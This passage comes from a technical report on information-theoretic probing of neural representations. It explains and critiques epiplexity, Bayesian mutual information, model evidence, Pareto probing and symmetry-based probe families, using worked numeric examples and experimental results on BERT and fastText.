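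EDL would be misleading as a score for representations. For the MNIST results at 31,936 labels, it is roughly 570 nats for the CIFAR network, 1,810 for the pixels and 750 for the autoencoder. By this measure the autoencoder seems far better than the pixels, although its final loss is higher. A higher final loss raises the baseline and shrinks the area above it, which lowers EDL.

Epiplexity, the measure that Finzi and colleagues propose, has the same kind of baseline but describes data. They consider all programs that can assign probabilities to a dataset $X$ within a time limit $T$, and select the one with the shortest total code:

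$$P^* = \arg\min_{P} \left\{ |P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right] \right\},$$

where $|P|$ is the length of the program in bits. The epiplexity of the data is $|P^*|$, and the remaining term is their time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity is meant to capture the structure that a learner with limited computation can extract, while the entropy covers whatever looks random to that learner.

Nobody can search all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. Their simpler estimate is the area between the training curve and the final loss. As they acknowledge, this isn't rigorous, because it subtracts one upper bound from another, which doesn't bound the difference, and it doesn't guarantee that a program of the estimated length would run within the time limit. A stricter method, typically two to ten times slower, encodes how a student network learns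 from data that a teacher network generates. The simpler estimate is usually several times larger, but the two methods rank datasets in mostly the same order.

Finzi and colleagues point out that epiplexity and SDL serve opposite goals. Whitney and colleagues want a small area, which means the representation leaves a probe little to learn. Finzi and colleagues look for data with a large area, hoping that a model trained on it will acquire structure it can reuse elsewhere. They estimate that text has more epiplexity than images, and that over 99% of the information in one large set of small images is unpredictable detail.

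Their experiments with cellular automata show why the area above the final loss should be reported together with the final loss. A cellular automaton here is a row of cells that changes step by step according to a fixed rule, and a language model learns to predict the row after 48 steps. Under rule 54, the loss keeps falling slowly, which gives a large area. Rules 15 and 30 both give a small area, rule 15 because the model learns it almost immediately and rule 30 because the loss never falls. With a fixed tolerance between those two final losses, SDL would be small for rule 15 and infinite for rule 30.

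## Bayesian mutual information: what an agent extracts after N examples

Pimentel and Cotterell's Bayesian mutual information measures how much a representation improves a learner's predictions once the learner has seen $N$ particular examples. It falls between V-information, which assumes that the best predictor in the family is already known, and codelength and SDL, which add up the losses incurred while learning a good predictor. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* argues that a representation carries the same information about a label as the sentence it encodes. That result holds for an observer who knows the true distribution, and Pimentel and Cotterell revise it by replacing this observer with one who has to learn.

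### Learning from N examples

The learner is a Bayesian agent, which here means a mathematical object with two parts. One is a set of probability distributions indexed by parameters $\theta$, such as a probe's weights. The other is a prior, which assigns a probability to each $\theta$ before any data arrive. Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior after the agent has seen the examples $d_N = \{(r_1, y_1), \dots, (r_N, y_N)\}$:

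$$p_\theta(\theta \mid d_N) \propto p_\theta(\theta) \prod_{n=1}^{N} p_\theta(y_n \mid r_n, \theta).$$

To predict a new label, the agent averages over all parameters, weighted by the posterior. The resulting prediction is its belief:

$$p_\theta(y \mid r, d_N) = \int p_\theta(y \mid r, \theta)\, p_\theta(\theta \mid d_N)\, d\theta.$$

The agent also has a belief $p_\theta(y \mid d_N)$ for predicting the label without the representation.

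Bayesian entropy is the average surprisal of the true labels under the agent's belief:

$$H_\theta(Y \mid d_N) = -\sum_y p(y) \log p_\theta(y \mid d_N).$$

The average uses the true probabilities $p(y)$ and the logarithm uses the agent's, so this is a cross-entropy.

In the first example of this report, three quarters of the words are nouns and the rest are verbs. Suppose that an agent considers only two possibilities, that the share of nouns is 0.75 or that it is 0.5, and finds them equally likely at first. It then predicts a noun with probability 0.625. One observed word changes this as follows:

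| Data seen | Probability of a noun | Bayesian entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.625 | 0.862 |
| One noun | 0.650 | 0.845 |
| One verb | 0.583 | 0.899 |

The true entropy is 0.811 bits in every row because it is calculated as if the proportions were known, so a sample doesn't change it. Bayesian entropy falls if the first word is a noun and rises if it is a verb. Its average over both cases is 0.858 bits, so seeing one word helps on average, although a particular word can mislead the agent.

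Bayesian mutual information is the difference that the representation makes:

$$I_\theta(R \to Y \mid d_N) = H_\theta(Y \mid d_N) - H_\theta(Y \mid R, d_N).$$

The second term averages the surprisal $-\log p_\theta(y \mid r, d_N)$ over the true joint distribution of $R$ and $Y$. Both terms are easy to estimate with a labelled test set, since each is an average surprisal on new examples.

### Averaging over the truth or over beliefs

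Cognitive scientists and researchers in active learning, where an algorithm chooses which examples to have labelled, had already defined entropy for an agent with imperfect knowledge. Their version, which Pimentel and Cotterell call belief entropy, uses the agent's own probabilities for the average too:

$$H_b(Y) = -\sum_y p_\theta(y) \log p_\theta(y).$$

It measures how uncertain the agent is, whether or not the agent is right. Gallistel and King, who use it in a book on memory and computation, call its subjectivity "deeply unsettling".

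The two definitions differ in a small example. Let $R$ and $Y$ be independent fair bits, so $R$ contains no information about $Y$. The agent has seen no data and assigns probability 2/3 to the two bits matching. They match half of the time, with a surprisal of 0.585 bits, and differ half of the time, with a surprisal of 1.585 bits, so the average surprisal is 1.085 bits.

| | Without $R$ (bits) | With $R$ (bits) | Information (bits) |
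|---|---|---|---|
| True entropy | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Belief entropy | 1 | 0.918 | 0.082 |
| Bayesian entropy | 1 | 1.085 | −0.085 |

Seeing $R$ makes the agent more confident but makes its predictions worse. Belief information is positive here because it measures the gain in confidence, while Bayesian information is negative because it measures the change in prediction quality. A probing experiment needs Bayesian information because it tests how well the probe predicts. In active learning, the algorithm has to choose which examples to label before it has their labels, so belief information may be the best available substitute.

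The probability of 2/3 doesn't quite follow from the agent as Pimentel and Cotterell define it. They add the observed class, coded as a 1 in that class's position, to a vector $\theta$ of probabilities. Rescaling the sum would give a match a probability of 3/4 on average, for a loss of 0.208 bits. To get 2/3, the observed class must instead add one to the prior's counts, as though the agent had already seen one matching label. The result has the same sign in both versions, but only the second agent can correct its mistake as it sees more labels. After 100 labels, split evenly, its extra count raises the probability of a match to just 0.505. No value of $\theta$ lets the first agent predict that a match and a mismatch are equally likely for both values of $R$.

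### Symmetry

Ordinary mutual information is the same in both directions. Pimentel and Cotterell prove that Bayesian mutual information is symmetric for every true distribution if and only if the agent's beliefs obey Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{p_\theta(y \mid r)}{p_\theta(y)} = \frac{p_\theta(r \mid y)}{p_\theta(r)}.$$

If the rule holds, the two directions average the logarithm of the same ratio. For the converse, suppose the true distribution puts all its probability on a single pair $(r, y)$. Each direction is then a single logarithm, so symmetry makes the two ratios equal for that pair. This works for any pair, so the rule must hold for all of them.

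The usual probe predicts labels from vectors and assigns no probabilities to the vectors themselves, so the information that labels give about vectors is undefined for it. Akhondzadeh, Lingam and Bojchevski (2023) overlook the condition for symmetry in *Probing Graph Representations*, where they use Bayesian mutual information to find out what chemical properties networks encode in their representations of molecules. They list symmetry among the measure's properties, although their probes are linear predictors from the vector to the chemical property.

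### Why processing can help

The data processing inequality also fails for Bayesian agents. The counterexample of Pimentel and Cotterell uses a count $R$ that follows a Poisson distribution with mean $\lambda$, and a label that is 1 with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R - \lambda)}}.$$

The agent knows this formula but not $\lambda$. If it receives $Z = R - \lambda$ instead of $R$, it can calculate the label probabilities exactly.

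Suppose the true mean is 4 and the agent considers means of 4 and 6 equally likely. When the count is 5, the label is 1 with probability 0.731. If the mean were 6, that probability would be 0.269. The agent averages the two and predicts 0.5, so its expected surprisal is 1 bit. Given $Z = 1$, it predicts 0.731 and its expected surprisal is 0.84 bits.

The subtraction is reversible, so it leaves the mutual information unchanged. It helps because it uses the true mean, which the agent would otherwise need data to learn. A pretrained network can help a probe in a similar way, because it learned from a large amount of text before the probe's training began.

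V-information can also rise with processing, but because of limits on the probe rather than a lack of data. For example, a linear probe cannot extract the xor of two bits with any amount of data, because no linear function computes it. The Poisson agent has the right formula and lacks only data, so its disadvantage shrinks as it learns the mean from examples.

### When mutual information is an upper bound

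Pimentel and Cotterell sum up one of their theorems by saying that no agent can extract more than the true mutual information. The theorem itself has a condition. The agent's belief without the representation has to be at least as close to the true label proportions as the average of its beliefs with the representation:

$$\mathrm{KL}\left(p(y) \,\|\, p_\theta(y \mid d_N)\right) \le \mathrm{KL}\Big(p(y) \,\Big\|\, \sum_r p(r)\, p_\theta(y \mid r, d_N)\Big).$$

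The proof starts from the difference between the two kinds of information,

$$I(R;Y) - I_\theta(R \to Y \mid d_N) = \mathrm{KL}_R - \mathrm{KL}_\varnothing,$$

where $\mathrm{KL}_R$ is the average error of the belief with the representation and $\mathrm{KL}_\varnothing$ is the error of the belief without it. Averaging predictions over $R$ cannot increase their KL divergence from the truth, so $\mathrm{KL}_R$ is at least as large as the right-hand side of the condition. The condition makes that side at least as large as $\mathrm{KL}_\varnothing$, and the difference is therefore never negative.

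Without the condition, an agent can seem to gain information about $Y$ from an $R$ that carries none. Let $R$ and $Y$ again be independent fair bits. An agent that predicts $Y = 1$ with probability 0.9 without $R$, and with probability 0.5 when it sees $R$, has a Bayesian mutual information of 0.737 bits, all of it due to the bad prediction without $R$. Experimenters can usually avoid this by estimating the label proportions from counts, since these estimates quickly become accurate when there are few label types. An agent whose belief without $R$ is the average of its beliefs with $R$ always meets the condition.

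### The limits with unlimited data

Pimentel and Cotterell call a belief well-formed if the true distribution is one of those the agent considers possible. For such agents they prove that

$$\lim_{N \to \infty} I_\theta(R \to Y \mid d_N) = I(R;Y).$$

The posterior concentrates on the true parameters, and the agent's predictions approach the true probabilities. If the agent considers only finitely many parameter values, this holds as long as its prior gives each of them nonzero probability. For continuous parameters, the proof relies on the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, which gives conditions under which the posterior becomes a narrow normal distribution around the true value.

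An agent is misspecified if the true distribution is not among those it considers. Its posterior then concentrates on the parameters with the lowest expected loss, and Bayesian mutual information converges to V-information, where $\mathcal V$ contains every distribution that has some probability under the prior.

Both proofs require a single best parameter value, which an MLP probe never has, because swapping two of its hidden units changes its weights without changing its predictions. Its predictions may still converge, but the theorem doesn't prove that they do. For a misspecified agent, the limit is guaranteed to be nonnegative only if the agent can learn to ignore the representation, a condition that Xu and colleagues built into their definition of V-information. The first agent in the two-bit example doesn't meet this condition because it can't unlearn its mistake, and its Bayesian mutual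 information stays at −0.208 bits however much data it sees.

Before the limit, the measure distinguishes representations that V-information treats as equal. In the earlier example with one useful coordinate, a logistic probe could extract 0.368 nats whether the vector had 10 coordinates or 1,000. For a weak prior and large $N$, Bayesian mutual information is roughly

$$I_{\mathcal V}(R \to Y) - \frac{d}{2N} \text{ nats},$$

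where $d$ is the number of coordinates. After 20,000 labels, this is still 0.368 nats for the 10 coordinates but only 0.343 for the 1,000.

### The excess loss as information about the parameters

A predictor's cross-entropy is the true entropy plus a KL divergence. Pimentel and Cotterell show that, for an agent with well-formed beliefs that obey Bayes' rule, this divergence is also a Bayesian mutual information:

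$$H_\theta(Y \mid d_N) = H(Y) + I_\theta(Y \to \Theta \mid d_N).$$

The last term is the information that the next label gives the agent about the true parameters $\hat\theta$:

$$I_\theta(Y \to \Theta \mid d_N) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p_\theta(\hat\theta \mid y, d_N)}{p_\theta(\hat\theta \mid d_N)}.$$

By Bayes' rule, the fraction equals $p(y) / p_\theta(y \mid d_N)$, and the average logarithm of that is the KL divergence.

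For example, the agent with two possible shares of nouns has a Bayesian entropy of 0.862 bits before it sees any data, 0.051 bits above the true entropy. Observing a noun raises the probability it gives the true share from 0.5 to 0.6, a gain of 0.263 bits in log probability. Observing a verb lowers that probability to 1/3, a loss of 0.585 bits. Since three quarters of the words are nouns, the agent gains an average of $0.75 \times 0.263 - 0.25 \times 0.585 = 0.051$ bits from a label, which equals the excess entropy caused by its imperfect prediction of that label.

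The same decomposition explains how the measure relates to description length. The online code, with one label per block, pays the agent's surprisal on each label in turn. Its expected length for a dataset of $N$ labels is therefore a sum of Bayesian entropies,

$$\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} H_\theta(Y \mid R, D_n),$$

where each term is an average over possible samples $D_n$ of $n$ examples. For an exact Bayesian agent, this is also the expected negative logarithm of the model evidence. Subtracting the true entropy $H(Y \mid R)$ from each term leaves SDL, measured from that entropy. SDL is then the total information that the dataset gives the agent about its parameters.

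In the example with two possible shares, this total cannot exceed 1 bit, because raising the probability of the true share from one half to 1 takes 1 bit. With continuous weights the total has no upper limit, which is why SDL diverges.

A misspecified agent has a further loss that no amount of data removes. If $\theta^*$ are its best parameters, then

$$H_\theta(Y \mid d_N) = H(Y) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_{\theta^*}) + I_\theta(Y \to \Theta = \theta^* \mid d_N).$$

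The middle term is the loss that remains when the agent has learned everything it can. Pimentel and Cotterell prove that such an agent learns less about its best parameters than one would infer from its excess loss.

They prefer Bayesian mutual information to description length and SDL because it converges. This is a weak reason, because Bayesian mutual information describes one point on the learning curve, while the other two are areas bounded by it. The codelength also converges once it is divided by $N$.

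Summing Bayesian mutual information over a dataset also gives a total that grows without limit, which is the number of bits the representation saves. In the earlier example with 800 labels, a code that learns only the label proportions needs about 804 bits. The codes that use the two representations need 204 and 515 bits, so the representations save about 600 and 290 bits.

Description length and Bayesian mutual information differ less than Pimentel and Cotterell suggest. They describe codelength and SDL as measures of the probe's size and say that ease of extraction should instead depend on how much the learner knows about the task. But the online code adds up, over every $N$, the same losses that Bayesian mutual information uses, and never measures the probe's size directly.

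### Experiments in four languages

Pimentel and Cotterell tested two tasks, predicting parts of speech and dependency labels, in Basque, English, Marathi and Turkish. The representations came from BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, a BERT variant that reuses the same weights in every layer. The baselines were fastText and fixed random vectors, which both give each word a single vector.

For each task and language they ran 50 experiments, with dataset sizes spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from a single example to the whole treebank. Each experiment drew the settings of its probe at random:

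- no hidden layer (a linear probe), one or two
- 32 to 1,024 hidden units
- a dropout rate between 0 and 0.5.

It then trained a probe with these settings on every representation. The prior over each weight was a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. For the prediction without a representation, the agent counted the labels and added one to each count:

$$p_\theta(y \mid d_N) = \frac{\text{count}(y) + 1}{N + K},$$

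where $K$ is the number of label types. With no data, both beliefs give every label the same probability, so the information starts at zero.

For parts of speech, the curve for random vectors rose more slowly than the fastText curve and gradually approached it, most clearly in English. The theory predicts this because both representations have the same mutual information with the tag, but only fastText lets a probe generalise from one word to another.

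In English, information about parts of speech was easier to extract from ALBERT than from BERT or RoBERTa. In the other three languages, multilingual BERT was about as informative as fastText for part-of-speech tagging. In the 2020 experiments, BERT also had no advantage over fastText on this task in Basque and Turkish, but it did have one in Marathi.

Earlier work had claimed that part-of-speech tagging is too easy a task to distinguish between representations. Pimentel and Cotterell reply that it becomes hard enough when the probe has few labelled examples. With the full treebank, the part-of-speech curves seemed close to levelling off in English, Basque and Turkish, while the dependency-label curves were still rising. The curves cannot distinguish between two possible explanations: dependency labelling may be a harder task, or the representations may make its labels harder to extract.

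With few examples of English dependency labels, BERT and its relatives had negative Bayesian mutual information, so the probes predicted worse than the label counts alone. FastText had positive information even then. Pimentel and Cotterell attribute the negative values to the combination of long vectors and a weak prior, which lets the agent fit accidental patterns in the few examples it has.

Such a result reflects the learner as much as the vectors. In an extreme case, Akhondzadeh and colleagues used ordinary linear regression to predict a molecule's asphericity (how far its shape is from a sphere) from the vectors of one graph network, and the held-out $R^2$ was −52.9. The squared error was about 54 times the variance of the target, whereas a regression that ignored the vectors would have had an $R^2$ of about zero.

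For most comparisons, Pimentel and Cotterell plot Pareto curves, which keep a run only if no run with as few or fewer examples did better. A Pareto curve never falls, and it favours runs with lucky settings or a lucky sample. The negative values appear in a separate plot that fits a smooth polynomial to the runs. Each dataset size had only one run per representation, so the polynomial's height at the smallest sizes depends on a handful of probes with different settings. The general pattern is plausible, but the experiment is too small to show how many examples it takes for BERT to start helping.

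### One setting in place of the posterior

The theory describes an agent that averages over all possible settings of its weights. Nobody can calculate that average exactly for an MLP, so Pimentel and Cotterell use the single most probable setting, the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, which they find by ordinary training with a penalty on large weights. Akhondzadeh and colleagues use the same approximation with linear probes.

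Using a single setting of the probe's weights can give much more confident predictions than averaging over the posterior. For example, a probe might have one weight, an input that is always 1, and the same prior standard deviation of 10. After training on one noun, its most probable weight is 3.36, which gives another noun a probability of 0.966, while averaging over the posterior gives 0.92. If the next word is a verb, its surprisal is 4.9 bits with the single setting and 3.7 bits with the average.

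Some of the negative information on dependency labels may therefore be due to the shortcut. A full average over weight settings would probably give less confident predictions when the data are few, because many different settings fit a few examples and disagree about new ones. The information could still be negative, as it was in the two-bit example, where the agent's prediction was an exact average. But if the true parameters were drawn from the agent's prior, and both of the agent's beliefs came from one consistent model, seeing $R$ could not hurt on average, because the rule that conditioning reduces entropy would apply to the labels, the data and the parameters together. Negative information thus indicates an unlucky sample or a prior that fits the world badly when the agent is exact and consistent, and it can also indicate poor training when the agent is a neural probe.

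When a single parameter setting replaces the posterior, the measure is the cross-entropy of the smoothed label counts minus the probe's held-out cross-entropy. The first term is the same for every representation and soon settles near $H(Y)$. With 17 tags, the error from estimating their proportions is very roughly $16/(2N)$ nats, or 0.008 nats after 1,000 labels. The second term is the ordinary learning curve. The reported curves are therefore close to upside-down learning curves, and at any given $N$ they rank the representations exactly as held-out loss does. The subtraction still makes the scale easier to read, because zero means that the representation doesn't help.

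The random probe settings also depart from the theory. A Bayesian agent has one prior and keeps it as data arrive. Each of the 50 experiments had its own architecture and dropout rate, so a curve connects results from up to 50 different agents. The curve shows roughly what a researcher could achieve with each amount of data by trying various probes, rather than how one agent learns.

### Dependence on the prior, the sample and N

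Pimentel and Cotterell say that any prior could be chosen, and they choose theirs to favor no particular relationship between the vectors and the labels. But priors that give the same predictions before any data can lead to very different predictions after a few examples.

Suppose nouns and verbs are equally common overall, and an agent predicts each word's tag from that word's earlier occurrences, adding a constant to the count of each tag. The agent has seen one word once, as a noun. The table shows how much information, in bits, the word gives about its next tag, depending on whether it is always a noun or a noun half the time.

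| Constant added to each count | Always a noun | Noun half of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.415 | −0.085 |
| 0.1 | 0.874 | −0.855 |

Before the first occurrence, both agents predict each tag with probability 0.5. After it, the one with the smaller constant predicts a noun with probability 0.917, which pays off if the word is unambiguous and is costly if it isn't. Which agent extracts more information depends on how many words are ambiguous. (The value of −0.085 bits is the same as in the two-bit example because that agent also behaved as though it had seen one coincidence.)

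Pimentel and Cotterell's prior on the weights is very weak. A weight of 1 adds a penalty of 0.005 nats for the whole dataset, while the loss on a single label is 2.8 nats if a probe spreads its probability evenly over 16 tags. A stronger prior might well remove the negative values. In *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021) varied the strength of this penalty for linear probes on BERT in German. With a weak penalty, even these linear probes had a much higher loss on test data than on training data. Experimenters who report Bayesian mutual information should therefore state the prior along with $N$, and ideally show the curve for more than one prior.

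The measure also depends on which $N$ examples the agent has seen, because $d_N$ stands for a particular sample, but a researcher usually wants to know about samples of that size in general. Even a logistic probe's excess loss varies from sample to sample, and the spread is likely to be larger for a neural probe with few labels, because its initial weights are also random. Averaging over several samples at each $N$ would separate a difference between representations from chance variation.

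The ranking of representations can still change with $N$. In Whitney and colleagues' handwritten-digit experiment, Bayesian mutual information would rank the autoencoder first with 60 labels and last with 31,936, as validation loss did. Pimentel and Cotterell are more interested in how fast the information rises than in its value at any one dataset size, so they plot it over the whole range of sizes, where such a change in ranking would be visible.

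## Choosing the probe family

V-information depends on the predictive family, Bayesian mutual information on the prior, and description length on the learner. For example, a linear probe extracts nothing about the xor of two bits, while a probe that multiplies its inputs extracts all of it. Anyone comparing representations therefore needs a reason for allowing some probes and not others. Two approaches are to use the labels to choose between probes and to derive the probe's form from the network.

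### Model evidence

Immer and colleagues score a representation and a probe as a pair. Their probe specification $P$ consists of an architecture and a prior over its weights $\theta$. The model evidence is the probability that the pair gives to all the labels in a dataset, averaged over the prior:

$$p(y_{1:N} \mid r_{1:N}, P) = \int p(\theta \mid P) \prod_{n=1}^{N} p(y_n \mid r_n, \theta)\, d\theta.$$

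By the chain rule of probability, this is also a product of one prediction per label. Taking negative logarithms gives

$$-\log_2 p(y_{1:N} \mid r_{1:N}, P) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} -\log_2 p(y_n \mid r_n, d_{n-1}, P),$$

where $d_{n-1}$ stands for the first $n-1$ examples. Each term is the surprisal of a Bayesian agent that has learned from the earlier examples. The sum is therefore the online codelength with one label per block, except that the agent's prior prediction replaces the uniform code for the first label.

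Suppose a word has a single fixed vector and occurs four times. A rigid probe always assigns probability ½ to each of the two labels, noun and verb. A flexible probe has one parameter, the share of nouns, with a uniform prior between 0 and 1. After $a$ nouns and $b$ verbs, it predicts a noun with probability $(a+1)/(a+b+2)$.

| Tags | Evidence, rigid | Evidence, flexible |
|---|---|---|
| Noun, noun, noun, noun | 1/16 (4 bits) | 1/5 (2.3 bits) |
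| Noun, verb, noun, verb | 1/16 (4 bits) | 1/30 (4.9 bits) |

In the first row, the flexible probe gives the true tags probabilities of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5, which multiply to 1/5. It loses in the second row because the probabilities of the 16 possible tag sequences must add up to 1. A probe that can fit many sequences has to give each one less probability, so the evidence penalises needless flexibility without a separate penalty term or held-out data.

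A representation's score is the highest evidence any allowed probe specification reaches with it. Immer and colleagues allow linear probes and MLPs with one or two hidden layers of 100 units, and they tune the width of the prior for each layer. Two representations may therefore get different probes. Strictly, Alice would also have to tell Bob which specification she picked after seeing the labels. That takes 1.6 bits for the architecture and a little more for each prior width. These extra bits hardly matter unless every weight has its own prior width.

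### Approximating the integral

Nobody can calculate the integral exactly for an MLP. Immer and colleagues use the Laplace approximation, which finds the most probable weights $\theta^*$ and treats the posterior as a normal distribution around them:

$$\ln p(y_{1:N} \mid r_{1:N}, P) \approx \ln p(y_{1:N} \mid r_{1:N}, \theta^*) + \ln p(\theta^* \mid P) + \frac{d}{2}\ln 2\pi - \frac{1}{2}\ln\det H.$$

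Here $d$ is the number of weights, and $H$ is the Hessian of the negative log of prior times likelihood at $\theta^*$. The first term measures the fit, and the others penalize complexity. If the data determine every weight, $\det H$ grows roughly as $N^d$, so the last term is a penalty of about $\tfrac{d}{2}\ln N$ nats, as in the online code for logistic regression.

The Hessian $H$ is too large to store. With BERT's 768-number vectors, the first layer of an MLP probe has 76,800 weights, so its part of $H$ has 5.9 billion entries. Immer and colleagues replace this part with the Kronecker product of two matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for its outputs, which together have about 600,000 entries.

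The approximation also covers only one peak of the posterior. Reordering an MLP's hidden units leaves its predictions unchanged, and so does flipping the sign of every weight into and out of a unit (the probes use the tanh function, which is symmetric). One hidden layer of 100 units therefore has $100! \times 2^{100}$ equally good settings, and an approximation around one of them can understate the log evidence by as much as 433 nats, or 0.04 nats per label with 10,000 labels. This could favour a linear probe when the choice is close, but it affects all representations about equally when the probe architecture is the same.

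### Which probes and representations won

The experiments cover 28 tasks. In English, Arabic, Turkish, Marathi, German and Chinese, the probes predict part of speech, tense, number, case and dependency labels. Four more tasks use English sentences or passages. These include answering yes/no questions (BoolQ) and deciding whether one text follows from another (RTE and MultiNLI). For these four tasks, the representation is the average of the word vectors.

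FastText had higher evidence than multilingual BERT for tense, and for every word-level property in Turkish. BERT was ahead for case in the other languages and for dependency labels in all six languages. Immer and colleagues attribute the Turkish result to Turkish's long chains of suffixes, which fastText can use because it builds its vectors from pieces of words. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* estimated gains instead, and BERT again did worst against fastText in Turkish, so the result doesn't seem to be an artefact of using evidence as the measure.

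For word-level properties and dependency labels, the best probe usually had a hidden layer. For BoolQ and RTE, a linear probe was best with every representation, even though these are among the hardest tasks. The evidence was barely higher than for random vectors, so the probes were probably ignoring the representation and predicting the most common answer. A linear probe is the simplest probe that can do this, so the result doesn't indicate that the answers are linearly encoded.

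Linear probes can still be too flexible. Immer and colleagues gave each weight of a linear part-of-speech probe its own prior width, and tuning these widths pushed a large group of weights to zero for every representation. Such a sparse solution would have suited the earlier example, where only one coordinate in a thousand was useful.

They also report that random representations never beat pretrained ones, and present this as solving the problem Zhang and Bowman found. But this test is easier than Zhang and Bowman's, because the random baseline draws a new vector for every occurrence of a word. Its vectors therefore contain no information about the label, and any held-out score should rank it last. Zhang and Bowman's untrained networks preserved information about each word and its neighbours. The nearest equivalent here is a baseline with one random vector per word, which, as expected, did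 better than pure noise.

### Reporting the whole trade-off

Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, train many probes instead of picking one, and plot accuracy against complexity. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate, and the optimal probes for a representation form its Pareto frontier. If complexity has an upper limit, the area under the frontier, called the Pareto hypervolume, summarises it in one number.

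They measure complexity in four ways, two of which apply to a linear probe with weight matrix $W$:

- The rank is the number of nonzero singular values of $W$, which is the number of independent directions in the vector that the probe uses.
- The nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values, so it also depends on how large the weights are.
- The label-shuffled measure works for any architecture. It is the accuracy that the same kind of probe reaches on its own training data after the experimenter has shuffled the labels.
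- The fully shuffled measure also scrambles the order of the words before the network reads them.

Unlike Hewitt and Liang's control task, the shuffling can give two occurrences of the same word different labels. It measures only memorisation, so training accuracy is the right score for it.

For each language, task and representation, Pimentel and colleagues trained 100 linear probes and 50 probes with up to five hidden layers. The easy tasks were parts of speech and dependency labels. A lookup table already gets 72–87% of the tags and 58–68% of the dependency labels right. The hard task was dependency parsing, in which the probe has to find the word that each word depends on, choosing from the whole sentence. These are the hypervolumes with the label-shuffled measure:

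| Language | Tags, BERT | Tags, fastText | Dependency labels, BERT | Dependency labels, fastText | Parsing, BERT | Parsing, fastText |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| English | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Finnish | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| Marathi | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Turkish | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.35 |

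On the easy tasks, simple probes were as accurate as complex ones, and BERT had little or no advantage outside English. Parsing showed the expected trade-off between simplicity and accuracy, and a clear advantage for BERT in Basque, English and Finnish. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should probe for harder properties. The table supports this for three languages, but the gap in Turkish barely grew, and fastText stayed ahead in Marathi, which has by far the smallest treebank.

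The choice of complexity measure can change which representation scores higher. One baseline, called one-hot, gives each word its own vector and trains these vectors together with the probe. Another gives each word a fixed random vector. On Basque tags, the one-hot baseline has a hypervolume of 0.84 and the random one 0.58 if the nuclear norm measures complexity. With the label-shuffled measure, the hypervolumes are 0.57 and 0.63. A likely reason is that the trained vectors learn part of the task. The nuclear norm counts only the weights in $W$, whereas the label-shuffled measure captures how much the vectors and the probe can memorise together. The same problem weakens the paper's finding that one-hot vectors are the best representation for very simple probes.

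Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that results depend on the complexity measure and criticise description length for depending on a prior. They also try to connect the two by deriving a nuclear-norm penalty from a matrix normal prior. The derivation fails because that prior penalises the sum of the squared singular values, not the nuclear norm or its square.

### Copying the component that reads the vectors

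Another way to choose the family is to ask which part of the network reads the representation. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* that a probe should have exactly the form of that component. The probe's V-information is then the most that the component could extract. For a final layer that multiplies the vector by a matrix and converts the result into probabilities, this is the ordinary linear probe.

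They applied it to attention heads, the components through which a transformer passes information between words. An attention head has two weight matrices, $K$ and $Q$. It computes a score for each pair of words and rescales the scores into attention weights:

$$\alpha_{ij} = (K r_i)^\top Q\, r_j, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{e^{\alpha_{ij}}}{\sum_{j'} e^{\alpha_{ij'}}}.$$

The attentional probe starts with random $K$ and $Q$ and learns to predict a sentence's dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. The probability of a tree is the product of the weights on its links, divided by the sum of such products over all possible trees. A sentence of 20 words has about $5 \times 10^{24}$ possible trees, but a theorem about determinants gives the sum without listing them.

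The table shows results for each model's best layer in English, in bits per sentence. The last column is the V-information divided by 31.2 bits, a deep network's estimate of the mutual information.

| Model | Layer | V-information | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 7 | 28.0 | 90% |
| ALBERT | 7 | 27.7 | 89% |
| RoBERTa | 9 | 25.5 | 82% |

An untrained transformer did not make most of the tree available in this way. Earlier probes for syntax resembled the special case $K = Q$, which recovered at most 23 bits. Attention heads don't have this restriction, and it kept those probes from recovering several bits. The results for Basque, Tamil and Turkish were similar. The percentages depend on the deep network's estimate of the mutual information, so the true percentages are lower if that estimate is too low.

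Pimentel and colleagues then put the attention weights of BERT's own heads into the same formula, and none produced weights that closely resembled dependency trees. Several heads might each handle part of the tree, or a head might use syntax without its weights forming a tree. The V-information is only an upper limit on what one head extracts for this purpose, and nobody knows how far below that limit the real heads are.

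The principle is convincing when we know which component reads the representation, but it gives little guidance on a property that no single component has to read. A vector usually feeds several components, and we would choose a different probe family for each.

### Stability under changes of coordinates

Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, derive the family from a symmetry. Suppose two models compute final-layer vectors $h_1(x)$ and $h_2(x)$ of the same length for an input $x$, multiply them by matrices $\Lambda_1$ and $\Lambda_2$, and get the same output scores for every input:

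$$\Lambda_1 h_1(x) = \Lambda_2 h_2(x).$$

If the columns of $\Lambda_2$ are independent, we can solve for $h_2$ and get $h_2(x) = M h_1(x)$ for a fixed matrix $M$. This matrix has an inverse if the columns of $\Lambda_1$ are also independent and the vectors $h_1(x)$ span the whole space. If the output layer can add constants, the vectors can also differ by a fixed shift. Two models that behave identically can therefore have vectors that differ by an affine map, meaning an invertible matrix and a shift.

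Lee and Kondor conclude that a probe family should be stable under such maps, meaning that for every probe on $h_1$ it contains a probe that gives the same answers on $h_2$. Otherwise a property could look accessible in one model and inaccessible in the other because of an arbitrary choice of axes. They also want the family to be shallow, which they define as having scoring functions that form a finite-dimensional linear space. They prove that the only nonzero spaces of continuous functions meeting both conditions are the polynomials up to some fixed degree. Linear probes have degree 1, and the product that recovers the xor of two bits has degree 2.

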